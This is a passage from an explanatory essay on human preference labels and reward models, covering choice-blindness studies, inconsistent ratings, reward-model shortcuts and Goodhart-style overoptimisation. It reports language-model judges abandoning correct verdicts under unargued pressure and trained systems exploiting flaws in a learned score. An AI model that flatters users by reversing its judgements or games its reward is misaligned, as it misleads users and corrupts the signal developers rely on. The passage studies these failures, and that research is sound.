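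People notice more of the swaps when they have thought about the subject before. In a later experiment with moral and political opinions, they caught between a third and a half, according to Wu. Missing a swap can also affect later preferences. People who accepted a face they had not chosen tended to prefer it in later choices, and in another study, reversing people's answers to a political survey shifted how they intended to vote.

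Wu's March 2026 study applied the method to preference labelling. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of chatbot responses from a public dataset that Anthropic released in 2022. After ten of the choices, they saw a new page with only the response they had supposedly selected and had to justify it. Four of these ten pages showed the response they had rejected, under a heading that labelled it as the one they had chosen as better.

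Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 participants objected to none. One participant had chosen a response that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star. When the page instead showed her the rival response, which said that Lucifer is a planet, she praised it as "specific and accurate".

The written justifications make the result less dramatic than the 91% suggests:

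| What the justification referred to | Swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The participant said the response was the wrong one | 18 | 9% |
| Details of the response she had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Details of the response she had rejected | 42 | 21% |
| Nothing specific, such as "Good response. I like it" | 71 | 35.5% |

People clearly invented reasons for the wrong response in about a fifth of cases. In a third of cases they were still defending their real choice, perhaps from memory and without reading the page closely. Nine people who hadn't objected during the task described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards, which suggests that some noticed it but didn't object. Language models sorted the justifications into these groups, with a manual check.

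The swap also came after the choice, so it didn't alter the choice itself, which is what the developer keeps in ordinary labelling. Someone who fails to notice a substituted paragraph a second later might still pick the same response if she saw the pair again, but Wu didn't test that. We learn more from the experiment about the reasons evaluators write after choosing, which some developers also collect, than about their choices.

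The study's participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time. Anthropic's researchers had agreed with the company's evaluators about 63% of the time. If every pair had a right answer, and the researchers and evaluators erred independently and equally often, 63% agreement would mean that each group was wrong about a quarter of the time.

### Do language-model judges notice?

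Developers could replace people with language-model judges, so Wu put 15 models through a similar test on 200 pairs of responses. Each model chose a response and explained its choice. Wu then replied as if the model had chosen the other response ("Great, so you preferred Response A") and asked it to elaborate. Nine models went along with the error in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six in 4.1% to 33%.

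A model can detect the error by rereading its own earlier answer, which is still in its context. When Wu had the models choose without explaining, four of the 15 accepted the error significantly more often, with DeepSeek-R1 rising from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six still rejected it almost every time. Wu concludes that some models had been checking the claim against their written reasons, while others went back to the responses.

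Pressure had a far larger effect than misinformation. When Wu correctly stated the model's choice but said that the other response was much better and asked the model to reconsider, the median model switched its choice 91.4% of the time. This figure covers 13 models because a coding error invalidated the test for two others. Changing your mind when someone disagrees isn't always a fault, but Wu gave the models no argument for doing so.

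Most of the models were small or are now old, so the percentages may not hold for current ones. In routine use, a model acting as judge gives its verdict once and nobody disputes it, so the result matters most where a person discusses the verdict with the model before recording it.

### How much label error shows up in a reward model?

Wu's last experiment tested how unreliable labels affect a reward model. Wu swapped the labels on a random share of the same dataset's 160,800 training pairs, then trained reward models of two sizes, 86 million and two billion parameters. The usual measure of a reward model is accuracy, the share of new pairs in which it scores the preferred response higher. The smaller model's accuracy started at about two-thirds and fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped and by 4.5 points with 30% swapped. It reached 50%, the level of guessing, only when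 half the labels were swapped.

The average gap between the two scores shrank much sooner, halving at 16% swapped labels for the smaller model and 33% for the larger. Wu treats this as hidden damage, but the Bradley–Terry model predicts much of it. Suppose evaluators prefer one response 95% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 2.9. Randomly swapping 16% of the labels lowers the recorded share to about 80% and the gap to 1.4. The model's predictions become less confident, as they should, but it still ranks the better response first.

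Other findings are harder to dismiss. With 10% of labels swapped, the smaller model reversed its order on 11% of the test pairs compared with the clean version, but its overall accuracy hardly changed because many of the reversals cancelled out. Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while swapping them on the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. People's choices are presumably also least stable on close pairs, though Wu's evidence for this comes from the language models, not the human participants.

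Wu also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and judged the picks with the clean reward model. The benefit shrank as more labels were swapped and vanished at 50%, although every model's own score for its pick kept rising as the number of responses grew. The highest of 64 numbers will usually beat the highest of four even if the numbers are random, so a developer who watched only that score would not have noticed the problem.

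The two halves of the study are less closely connected than they seem. The 91% is the share of substitutions that went unnoticed, while the 10% or 30% is the share of wrong labels that Wu deliberately introduced. The study doesn't measure what share of real labels are wrong.

### Labels with no preference behind them

Some researchers think many of these labels shouldn't be called wrong, because the evaluator had no preference before being asked. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct a preference when asked for it, using whatever considerations come to mind. He and Sarah Lichtenstein had found in 1971 that people may choose A over B and yet assign B a higher number, which is hard to explain if both answers come from one stored ranking. The political scientist Philip Converse reported in 1964 that on several issues the same people gave almost random answers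 when asked the same question months apart.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply this work to preference labels. They distinguish a genuine preference from one constructed on the spot, from a "non-attitude", where the person has no view and answers to be cooperative, and from errors of measurement such as careless reading. They propose several checks:

- Show the same item on another day. Large changes suggest that the person had no opinion to report.
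- Reword the item and keep its meaning. If the answer changes, the person probably built it from the wording.
- Reverse the order of the options, which exposes people who take the first acceptable one.
- Compare answers to different items that involve the same value.

These checks miss an evaluator who is consistent but interprets the question differently. One person may always read "helpful" as informative and another as emotionally supportive, and researchers would have to interview them to find out.

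Ghafouri and colleagues tried the checks on two datasets in which people gave scores from 0 to 100. In PRISM, where people rated chatbot replies, the same person scored near-identical items at least 15 points apart in 136 of 683 pairs. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful a request was, one person gave 100 to a request for help with sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to another that meant the same thing. Of the paired ratings for requests with equivalent meanings, 70.8% were within 15 points of each other and 16.7% were more than 30 points apart.

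The team then classified 44 cases in which the same person had given an identical exchange scores at least 15 points apart. They attributed 57% to non-attitudes and 32% to constructed preferences. They chose these cases for their inconsistency, so the percentages don't describe preference data in general. They also used the content of an exchange to decide its category, counting a greeting, for example, as something nobody could have a real view on. Their finding that content predicts the category is therefore rather circular.

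They report that removing the most inconsistent people changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of the requests, because consistent people gave higher harm ratings. The consistent people weren't necessarily right, since someone who rates almost everything close to 100 will look very consistent. All of these results concern scores, which Christiano's team had already found to be less consistent than comparisons.

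There is a good reply to the more sweeping version of the argument, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept much of that reply. Suppose our evaluator chooses story A over story B in 75% of the situations where someone might ask her. If she judges the pair twice, her answers will agree only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²), which looks bad on a consistency check. But she still tends to prefer A, and the Bradley–Terry model can represent that tendency as a score gap of about 1.1. The majority of five independent answers would favour A about 90% of the time. This holds whether she had stored the preference beforehand or builds it afresh each time, provided she tends to arrive at the same choice.

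Whether this reply works depends on why her choices vary. Suppose she chooses A 95% of the time when it appears on the left and 55% of the time when it appears on the right. Randomising the positions gives the correct average of 75%, but a website that always puts A on the left will record 95%. Repeatedly shuffling the stockings would have evened out the choices in the stocking experiment, and developers can shuffle responses just as easily. But shuffling doesn't remove the influence of length or a confident tone, because these are part of the response itself. Someone who has no view on which answer is better but always picks the longer one will look perfectly consistent, and a reward model will learn her habit as if it were a preference.

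### The evaluator's state

Evaluators' judgements may also vary with how they feel. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that people who label text under prolonged strain may come to prefer responses that immediately offer comfort and validation. This effect would mostly average out if it happened to a few people at random times, but buying more labels wouldn't remove it if it shifted many people's preferences in the same direction.

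Suppose strain affects 20% of the labels on some kind of prompt and, in those labels, raises the chance of choosing the comforting response by 15 percentage points. The overall share choosing that response then rises by three points (0.2 × 0.15), say from 50% to 53%. In the Bradley–Terry model this is a score gap of only 0.12, but training can magnify it. With a penalty weight β of 0.1, the ideal result of training would multiply the comforting response's probability relative to its rival's by about 3.3 (e raised to 0.12/0.1).

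These numbers are invented, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say they have no direct evidence from people who label preferences. Reports of psychological strain come mainly from content moderators, who may work for the same contractors under similar conditions. If developers released the time of each label and an anonymous identifier for the person who made it, researchers could test the proposal by checking whether choices drift over a long session or after a run of disturbing prompts.

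### Repeating the question instead of asking why

It is hard to tell whether our evaluator's choice is worth learning from. If we ask for her reasons before she chooses, she may favour qualities that are easy to describe, as the poster students did, and abandon a good judgement that she couldn't explain. If we never ask, her record looks the same whether she saw something in the second story or picked it only because she had to pick one. Asking afterwards doesn't affect the choice, but the swapped responses show that a fluent explanation is poor evidence that she had the preference she describes.

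He can avoid part of the dilemma by showing her some of the pairs again a few weeks later, with the order reversed. She doesn't have to explain her choices, so the test can't push her towards what is easy to say, and it separates stable judgements from guesses. The nurses would presumably have passed such a test before anyone interviewed them, while most of Hodgson's judges failed one. A short gap or a memorable story would spoil the test, because she might remember her earlier answer and repeat it, which would make her look more reliable than she is. Repetition also can't reveal a mistake she makes every time, so he needs other readers to detect that.

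## Do learned preference models recognise quality or only features that accompany it?

Suppose our evaluator has compared a thousand pairs of stories and picked the longer one 70% of the time, because writers with more to say tend to write more. A reward model that only counted words would predict 70% of her choices without measuring plot or style. Ellis Page deliberately built such proxies for quality into his essay-grading program, but a reward model can learn them without anyone intending it, because training reinforces whatever lowers the loss.

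Length could also be part of her standard. One way to find out is to change only the length. If someone pads the second story with 200 words about the weather, and the score goes up while she likes the story less, the model has learned a shortcut. If someone corrects the grammar and both the score and her opinion improve, grammar is part of what she values. Accuracy on ordinary pairs can't distinguish a shortcut from something she values, because the feature and the quality usually occur together in those pairs.

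Reward models are well known to use length as a shortcut for judging quality. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) summarises research that attributes language models' bias towards long answers to reward models, and says that the bias tends to appear even after developers balance the training data. Correctness and fluency differ from length because removing errors from a text improves it. A reward model that detects errors has learned part of what quality is, but it may not have learned any other part.

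### Pairs without obvious errors

*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes errors out of the comparison to try to find out what else reward models have learned. Its test set, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of texts, including poems, mysteries, speeches and advertisements. Twenty language models wrote the texts, and an automatic filter discarded about 15% of them for bad grammar, factual inconsistencies or ignoring the instructions. Annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3, where 2 means competent but predictable and 3 means creative enough to publish. A pair entered the test set only if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text, the two texts' scores differed by at least one point, and the pair passed a check for confounding factors such as a large difference in length.

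Four scalar reward models gave the better text the higher score in 52.7% of pairs on average, and 14 language-model judges picked it in 53.9%, where guessing would give 50%. Reward models reach 95% on RewardBench, an older test that emphasises unsafe answers, factual errors and ignored instructions. Ying and colleagues conclude that current preference training mainly teaches models to detect errors. They contrast the scalar models with generative reward models, for which they report 81.8%. The individual accuracies of the seven reward models fit this contrast less clearly.

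| Reward model | Type | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B | Scalar | 46.8% | 53.5% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Scalar | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | Scalar | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Generative | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Generative | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Generative | 81.8% | 73.3% |

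The 81.8% is one model's score in one language. The other two generative models scored between 50.3% and 62.6%, and the average of all six generative scores is 64.6%. Ying and colleagues credit the written reasoning, but the two weaker models also reason before they answer. Reasoning didn't help the language-model judges either. OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length, scored 48.1% in English, while the best judge, Doubao-1.5-Pro, scored 68.7% without a reasoning mode. Something about RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B in particular seems to explain its success, and it isn't clear what. (All the judges date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may do better.)

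The scalar average also hides RM-Mistral's success. It ordered about 751 of the 1,200 English pairs correctly, whereas random guessing would average 600 and very rarely exceed 650. AceMath and Skywork-Gemma have identical English scores overall and in seven of the eight genres, so the table almost certainly has the wrong English scores for at least one of them. AceMath is also an odd model to include, since its developers built it to score mathematics. If both models' English scores are excluded, the scalar average is 54.7%.

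Ying and colleagues also stress how much the models' scores vary by genre. On Chinese poetry, AceMath scored 18.2% and Skywork-Gemma 81.8%. But nearly every score for Chinese poetry is a multiple of one eleventh, which suggests that this genre has only 11 pairs. AceMath would then have got two right and Skywork-Gemma nine. With 21 models and several small genres, guessing alone would produce some results like these.

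The pairs also aren't closely matched for length. The preferred English texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, although the medians are closer, at 962 and 792. Always picking the longer text might have beaten several of the reward models, and RM-Mistral's success may be partly due to length.

The test may also not isolate unstated taste. The annotators had eight hours of training, including 50 practice texts whose scores they discussed as a group. Under their rubric, text scores low if it follows a rigid template, such as a subheading for every paragraph, or uses a word like "quantum" outside science. For fiction, the rubric includes the familiar advice to show, not tell. The language-model judges received only an instruction to consider creativity, style and emotional resonance. A person who hadn't seen the rubric might have done badly too, like the students who hardly agreed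 about competent stories. Without a score for untrained readers, we can't tell whether 53% reflects a lack of taste or a lack of training in this standard.

Models that do receive such training can come close to human judges. In *MENLO*, Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025) collected ratings of how native-like chatbot responses were in 47 language varieties. The annotators followed detailed rubrics for fluency, tone, local tone and local facts, and their agreement was high, at 0.84 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. A language model trained on the ratings reached agreement comparable to the annotators'.

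Whitehouse and colleagues also tested untrained judges. Written rubrics raised accuracy by 2.5 percentage points on average when the judges graded one response at a time, but by only about one point when they saw two responses side by side. Seeing the second response raised accuracy by 10 to 18 points. Models, like people, seem to judge more accurately when they compare responses than when they score them one at a time. However, fluency and factual accuracy are close to the features that Ying and colleagues tried to remove, so these results don't show that a model can choose between two competent stories.

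### Do judges favour predictable stories?

Language models write more predictably after the training that turns them into assistants, so a model used as a judge might reward predictability instead of quality. Wataoka and colleagues found in 2024 that language-model judges score easily predicted text higher than people do. If the same training makes a model both write predictable stories and score them highly, developers who rely on it as a judge may not notice that the stories are getting duller.

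Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested this on two families of open seven-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. The developers of both had published copies from successive stages of training, including a base model, a version trained to imitate example answers and a version trained on preference labels by direct preference optimisation. Each copy wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts and judged pairs of stories from the other family.

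Nik Khah and Bahreini measured how predictable a story is by recording the probability that a language model assigned to each token (a word or word fragment) before seeing it. The story's surprise score is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities. When the other family's base model was used to compute the probabilities, the score for Zephyr's stories fell from 2.1 at the base stage to 1.6 after preference training, which is equivalent to raising the typical probability of each token from about 12% to 20%. OLMo-2's scores fell by 7% to 9%.

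So training clearly changed the writing. To see whether it also changed the judging, they showed each judge 200 pairs of stories in both orders and fitted this equation:

$$p_x = a + b\,(s_x - s_y) + c\,(\log l_x - \log l_y)$$

Here $p_x$ is the probability that the judge picks story $x$ over story $y$, $s$ is a story's surprise score and $l$ is its length. A negative $b$ means the judge tends to pick the more predictable story when length is held fixed.

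When the models were asked which story was better, OLMo-2's $b$ went from −0.057 in the base model to −0.069 in the final one. A typical pair differed by 0.40 in surprise, so the lean towards the more predictable story grew from about 2.3 to 2.8 percentage points. Zephyr's $b$ moved the other way, from 0.024 to 0.076. With only ten prompts, these estimates are very uncertain, but the data make it unlikely that the lean grew by much more than five percentage points, even on the pairs that differed most in surprise.

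Length and display order had much larger effects. When Nik Khah and Bahreini also asked which story was more creative, $c$ rose from 0.005 to 0.108 in OLMo-2 and from 0.121 to 0.202 in Zephyr. If the logarithms are natural, doubling a story's length raises the final judges' chance of picking it by about 7 and 14 percentage points. When the question was which story was better, Zephyr's judges moved towards longer stories, but OLMo-2's moved towards shorter ones. Swapping the order of the two stories changed a judge's probability of calling a given story more creative by an average of 15 points in both base models, 37 in the final OLMo-2 and 21 in the final Zephyr.

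Each judge also had to choose between a story and the same words in random order. When the question was which was better, every judge chose the real story at least 88% of the time. When the question was which was more creative, both base models passed but every trained model failed, and one Zephyr model picked the scrambled words 87% of the time. Nik Khah and Bahreini suggest that this model treats "creative" as "unusual". No judge reliably detected when a story answered the wrong prompt, even when asked which story was better, and accuracies ranged from 50% to 70%. If a prompt asked for something to be hidden until the last line, such a judge might well pick a polished story that hides nothing. Both model families are small by current standards, so larger models may do better.

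The main experiment could not fully separate predictability from training stage, because each pair combined stories from two stages and the more predictable story was usually from the later one. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to build pairs that differed only in predictability, but had trouble keeping the less predictable stories coherent. When they made the model choose its words more randomly, one story showed a river on a map, and the next line said the river "hasn't existed for centuries". The two researchers read eight pairs without knowing which story was which, and preferred the more predictable one in six. On pairs like these, a judge that favours predictable text may be responding to coherence, as a good reader would. The padding test at the start of this section works because people can lengthen a story without otherwise damaging it, but predictability seems much harder to change on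 its own.

### Learning scientific taste from citations

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) claim that a model can learn to recognise promising research from how other scientists respond to it. They formed 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million papers published up to 2024, matching the papers in each pair by subfield and date. One paper in each pair had at least eight more citations than the other, and the gap was at least 30% of the larger count. A language model read both titles and abstracts, wrote out its reasoning and predicted which paper had more citations. They trained it with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers. The trained model, Scientific Judge, is a generative reward model whose preference labels come from a whole research community.

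Tong and colleagues tested it on 1,000 new pairs with larger gaps, of at least 32 citations and 50%. They presented each pair in both orders and counted an answer only if it was right both times, so random guessing would score 25%. Their largest Qwen3 model, with 30 billion parameters, improved from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly above the 81.6% of GPT-5.4, a general model without this training. Part of the improvement in the weakest models must come from learning to ignore the order. One small model rose from 5.3% to 61.9%, and a starting score so far below 25% shows that its answers had been changing with the order.

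Training also improved the model's judgements of new material. On papers from 2025, later than any in the training pairs, the 30-billion-parameter model's score rose from 71.7% to 83.1%. A version trained only on computer science improved from 64.4% to 70.9% on physics and from 79.9% to 83.3% on mathematics. On 160 pairs of biology papers from another archive, the fully trained model improved from 65.0% to 70.6%, which is only nine more correct pairs. Training also helped when both papers were by the same computer scientist and from the same quarter, and when both were on very similar topics. So the model learned more than which authors or broad topics attract citations.

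A model can predict citations without recognising quality. Tong and colleagues define scientific taste partly as the ability to tell which of two papers will have the greater expected number of citations, so a model that forecasts citations well has taste by definition. But Scientific Judge reads only titles and abstracts. If two mathematics papers have the same title and abstract, but one contains a correct proof and the other a proof with a fatal gap, the model must rate them equally. In one published example, it correctly predicted that a paper on an optimisation algorithm would attract more citations than one on generating training data, because algorithms stay useful while data pipelines change quickly. This is a sensible forecast of demand, and a scientist choosing a project might reason the same way, but it doesn't depend on whether either paper is any good.

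Peer review provides a better test, because reviewers are supposed to read the whole paper. Tong and colleagues used review scores from ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and the citation-trained model picked the higher-rated paper in 88.5% of pairs, up from 76.8% before training. However, they kept only papers from the top and bottom tenth of each year's ratings, and removed those on which reviewers disagreed most or felt least confident. The median gap between the two papers in a pair was 6.1 points on a ten-point scale. Editors seldom need help choosing between papers that far apart, and the result is only weak evidence of how well the model would compare two competent papers.

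The model also predicted Altmetric scores, which measure online attention from sources such as news and social media, with 86.3% accuracy. It may therefore have partly learned what draws attention in general. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that citations are imperfect and that some important papers receive few at first. A model trained on early counts would learn to give such papers low scores.

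The Scientific Judge paper also cites Kant's idea of taste as a shared sense, but the model is closer to Kant's example of a host who knows what pleases his guests. Such a model can be useful to a scientist with a thousand abstracts to read, as long as she remembers that it predicts the community's reaction.

### Reading what a reward model responds to

Researchers can also look for shortcuts by studying the reward model's scores directly. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) did this in *SEAL*, much as Goldberg modelled his clinicians. They listed 19 features, such as harmlessness, helpfulness, eloquence and positive sentiment, and had GPT-4 Turbo mark which ones each text had. They then used regression to estimate each feature's weight in the reward model's score, allowing for differences between prompts.

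They applied this method to a small open reward model and to an earlier version that hadn't yet been trained on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses, the same one Wu later used. After that training, the weight of harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09 and that of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. A harmless text therefore scored about two points higher than a harmful one that was otherwise the same. In this case, preference training made the model give less weight to style and more to what the developers wanted.

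The trained model still contradicted the human choice in 26% of pairs. In 18% of pairs both versions contradicted it, and on these GPT-4 Turbo's labels also tended to favour the response the person had rejected. The reward model and GPT-4 Turbo may share a bias, or the human labels may be wrong. Revel and colleagues think ambiguous pairs explain much of the disagreement, which fits the low agreement Wu found on the same data. Counting all 26% as failures of the reward model would therefore overstate its errors.

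In a version of the padding test, they had another language model rewrite a random 1% of the pairs in a different tone while keeping the meaning. The reward model's agreement with the human choices fell from 74% to 71%, and the odds of a new disagreement rose by about 13% when the rewriting made the preferred text sound less positive. This suggests that the model gives some weight to a positive tone, though the effect is small. The test assumes that people would have made the same choices after the rewriting, but a person might reasonably prefer a kinder answer.

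Christian and colleagues tested ten open reward models without choosing features in advance. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary, up to 256,000 tokens, as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Of two models from the same developer, one scored "LOVE" highest and the other "freedom". The first gave its lowest scores mostly to slurs and words for violence, and the second mostly to fragments of computer code. Christian and colleagues think that the first model's training emphasised harmlessness and the second's helpfulness.

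Some of the patterns have nothing to do with quality. In all ten models, common words scored higher than rare ones as answers to a similar question about the "best" thing, partly because positive words are common. When Christian and colleagues allowed for that, the effect remained clear in only two models, but it remained in eight when they asked for the "worst" thing instead. They also found that reward models built on the same language model gave more similar scores. Some of a reward model's preferences therefore come from the text used to train its language model, before any training on preference labels.

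A more serious shortcut affects how models score groups of people. Christian and colleagues compared the models' rankings with those from a website where volunteers had ranked more than 7,000 things, people and ideas by choosing between pairs. The volunteers ranked "Black people" about 203rd, while the models ranked the term 6,591st on average. This is probably because words for minority groups appear often in the hateful texts that evaluators reject. A model can therefore lower its loss by penalising the words as well as the hatred, although nobody would defend a standard that counts the words themselves against a text.

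The correlation between the models' rankings and the volunteers' averaged 0.29 on Kendall's tau, which is based on the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order. Leaving ties aside, this means that the models and volunteers ordered about 65% of pairs the same way, compared with about 78% among the models themselves. The comparison with the volunteers is a little unfair to the models, because the volunteers saw pictures and could follow their personal tastes, and because developers train reward models on whole responses, not isolated words. Still, it suggests that agreement among several reward models is weak evidence that they agree with people.

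The regression can show that a reward model favours a cheerful tone only because sentiment was one of its 19 features. If a reward model had learned to penalise unfair clues, none of those features would capture it, and the effect would be in the unexplained part of the score along with the noise. Some features also take judgement to apply. A weight of 0.81 on "eloquent" helps only a reader who can already recognise eloquence, much as Sibley would expect. GPT-4 Turbo supplied the labels, and Revel and colleagues found that these could change with a different labelling model.

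Scoring every token can turn up things nobody would have listed, such as a high rank for "sonder", a recently invented word for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own. But whether a clue is fair depends on the rest of the story, so no list of single words could show whether a model responds to fairness. Christian and colleagues extended the search to short strings of tokens, and many of the highest-scoring strings were ungrammatical.

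Both methods describe the reward model, which may differ from the evaluator it learned from. Suppose an analyst finds that the model trained on our evaluator's choices gives low scores to stories whose narrator turns out to be dead. The evaluator may dislike the trick, or the few such stories in her pile may have been badly written. The analyst can commission a good story that uses the trick and a version that doesn't, and ask her to choose. If she does dislike the trick, he has put into words a part of her standard that she may never have stated, much as the researchers who interviewed the nurses did with the nurses' cues.

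## What happens when a system is trained to maximise a learned score for quality?

A reward model that predicts our evaluator's choices well on ordinary stories can still be a poor target, because training favours the stories the model overrates. This is another case of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. The law applies even when nobody is trying to cheat. The students who built BABEL set out to fool essay graders, but a training algorithm can find similar weaknesses by reinforcing whatever raises the score.

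### The best of a hundred stories

Developers can optimise against a score without any training. They have a model write a number of stories and keep the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-n sampling. Suppose each score is the sum of two parts:

$$\text{score} = \text{quality} + \text{error}$$

Quality and error are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The score is fairly good because it orders 75% of random pairs correctly, which is about how often Revel's team found that their reward model agreed with people.

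The best of 100 stories has an expected quality of about 2.5, but developers can see only the scores. These have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, so the highest of 100 scores is about 3.5 on average. Quality and error contribute equally to the spread of scores, so on average each makes up half of the highest score. The chosen story therefore has an expected quality of about 1.8.

Selection has still helped a lot, since the average story has a quality of 0. But anyone who trusted the score would expect a quality of 3.5. The errors average zero over all 100 stories, but the winner's error averages 1.8.

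*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives a general rule for how much of a high score reflects quality. When quality and error are independent and normally distributed, that share is the variance of quality divided by the variance of the score. This kind of error makes selection less efficient, but stories with higher scores are always better on average.

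### Rare but enormous errors

A small change to the errors removes that guarantee. Suppose a quirk of wording adds thousands of points to the score of one story in 1,000, with the amount varying from story to story. The other stories are scored as before. A test on random pairs would hardly detect the change, because at least 99.8% of pairs contain no such story. The table shows the expected quality of the chosen story.

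| Stories to choose from | Chosen by quality | Chosen by score, normal errors | Chosen by score, with rare huge errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

About ten of the 10,000 stories contain the quirk, and the one with the largest scoring error is chosen regardless of its quality. The developers would have done better to stop at 100 stories.

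*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two results about what happens as developers raise the required score without limit, assuming the score's error is independent of quality. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve, and its tail is sufficiently heavier than that of quality, the expected quality of the outputs that qualify falls back to the average. If the error has a light enough tail and quality has no upper limit, expected quality rises without limit.

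The reason is that when two normally distributed quantities have a large total, both are usually fairly large, since one very extreme value is much rarer than two moderate ones. If their distributions have heavy tails, one extreme value usually accounts for nearly all of a large total.

The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model doesn't reliably prevent this. The penalty averages β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the starting model's. Suppose the starting model writes a certain text once in a million attempts, and that text scores a million points. If training makes the model write it once in 1,000 attempts, the average score rises by about 1,000, while the KL divergence is only about 0.006. The model has barely changed by this measure, and nearly all its stories are as good or bad as before.

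Real reward models may not have such errors. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found that scores mostly looked light-tailed, especially on text written by a chat model. When they searched for strings with unusually high scores, they found only extremely improbable text with modest scores. Light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are also light-tailed, and future reward models could differ.

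The theorem also assumes that the score's errors are independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues think real errors are not. Selecting on a score with independent errors can waste effort, but it can't make expected quality worse than average. Stories can become worse than they were only if something that raises their score comes at the expense of quality.

### Leaving something out of the score

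Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study how this happens when a target omits something people care about. A simple example has two attributes. A short story has limited room, and the writer divides it between atmosphere $a$ and tension $t$:

$$\text{value} = \sqrt{a} + \sqrt{t}, \qquad a + t = 1$$

Because of the square roots, each extra bit of either attribute adds less value than the one before. The best story divides the room equally between the two and has a value of √0.5 + √0.5, or about 1.41. If the score counts only atmosphere, maximising it gives atmosphere all the room, and the value falls to 1.

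Such training can improve quality at first. A model that starts with $a$ at 0.1 writes stories worth 1.26, and their value rises to 1.41 as training raises $a$ to 0.5. With further training the score keeps rising, but the value falls to 1.26 when $a$ is 0.9 and 1.09 when $a$ is 0.99.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if a system maximises a target as far as possible, the target omits at least one attribute that people value, and the system settles into a final state, then every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. They assume that each attribute has a minimum, that the value to people rises continuously with every attribute, and that the target rises with every attribute it includes. They also assume that resources are limited, so that once the system reaches the limit, more of one attribute requires less of another.

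That alone doesn't make the outcome terrible. In the example, the loss stops at 0.41 because tension can't fall below zero. For the value to become arbitrarily low, the theorem requires that pushing the world too far in any direction becomes impossible or undesirable, and that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. If the story's value were log $a$ + log $t$, for instance, it would fall without limit as tension approached zero.

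The assumption about resources is the part of the theorem that fits writing least well. A clumsy writer can often add both atmosphere and tension by cutting sentences that contribute to neither. The theorem describes the result of optimisation once such easy improvements run out, so it is compatible with preference training making a mediocre model much better.

A target can also go wrong by rewarding something for its own sake when people like it for what it often leads to. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves, for a simple example, that even a slight confusion of means with ends in a learned reward can lead to severe misalignment. Our evaluator may like an opening that raises a mystery because she expects the ending to solve it. If the reward model rewards mysteries for their own sake, a story can score highly by raising one after another and solving none.

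### How quality rises and then falls

Researchers had often seen this kind of failure, but measuring it carefully would have required many human judgements. Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with a reward model with six billion parameters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses to general instructions, and the team trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimised for the smaller models' scores and used the gold model to measure the real result.

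As optimisation increased, the gold score first rose and then fell. They measured the amount of optimisation by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence, and fitted one curve for best-of-n sampling and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

$R$ is the gain in gold score, $\alpha$ determines the initial improvement, and $\beta$ determines how strongly overoptimisation reduces it. Both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model and the method, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the penalty weight. With invented values of 1 for $\alpha$ and 0.2 for $\beta$, the best-of-n gain peaks at 1.25 when $d$ is 2.5, which corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 responses. The gain falls back to zero when $d$ is 5.

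The team chose the form of the best-of-n curve using samples of up to 1,000 responses, and it still fit when they tested it on samples of up to 60,000. Larger reward models were harder to overoptimise. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly did better than chance. Larger language models gained less from the optimisation because they started out better, but they didn't overoptimise more.

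To explain the fall, Gao and colleagues use four versions of Goodhart's law that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished in 2018:

- Regressional: the score contains noise, as in the example with 100 stories.
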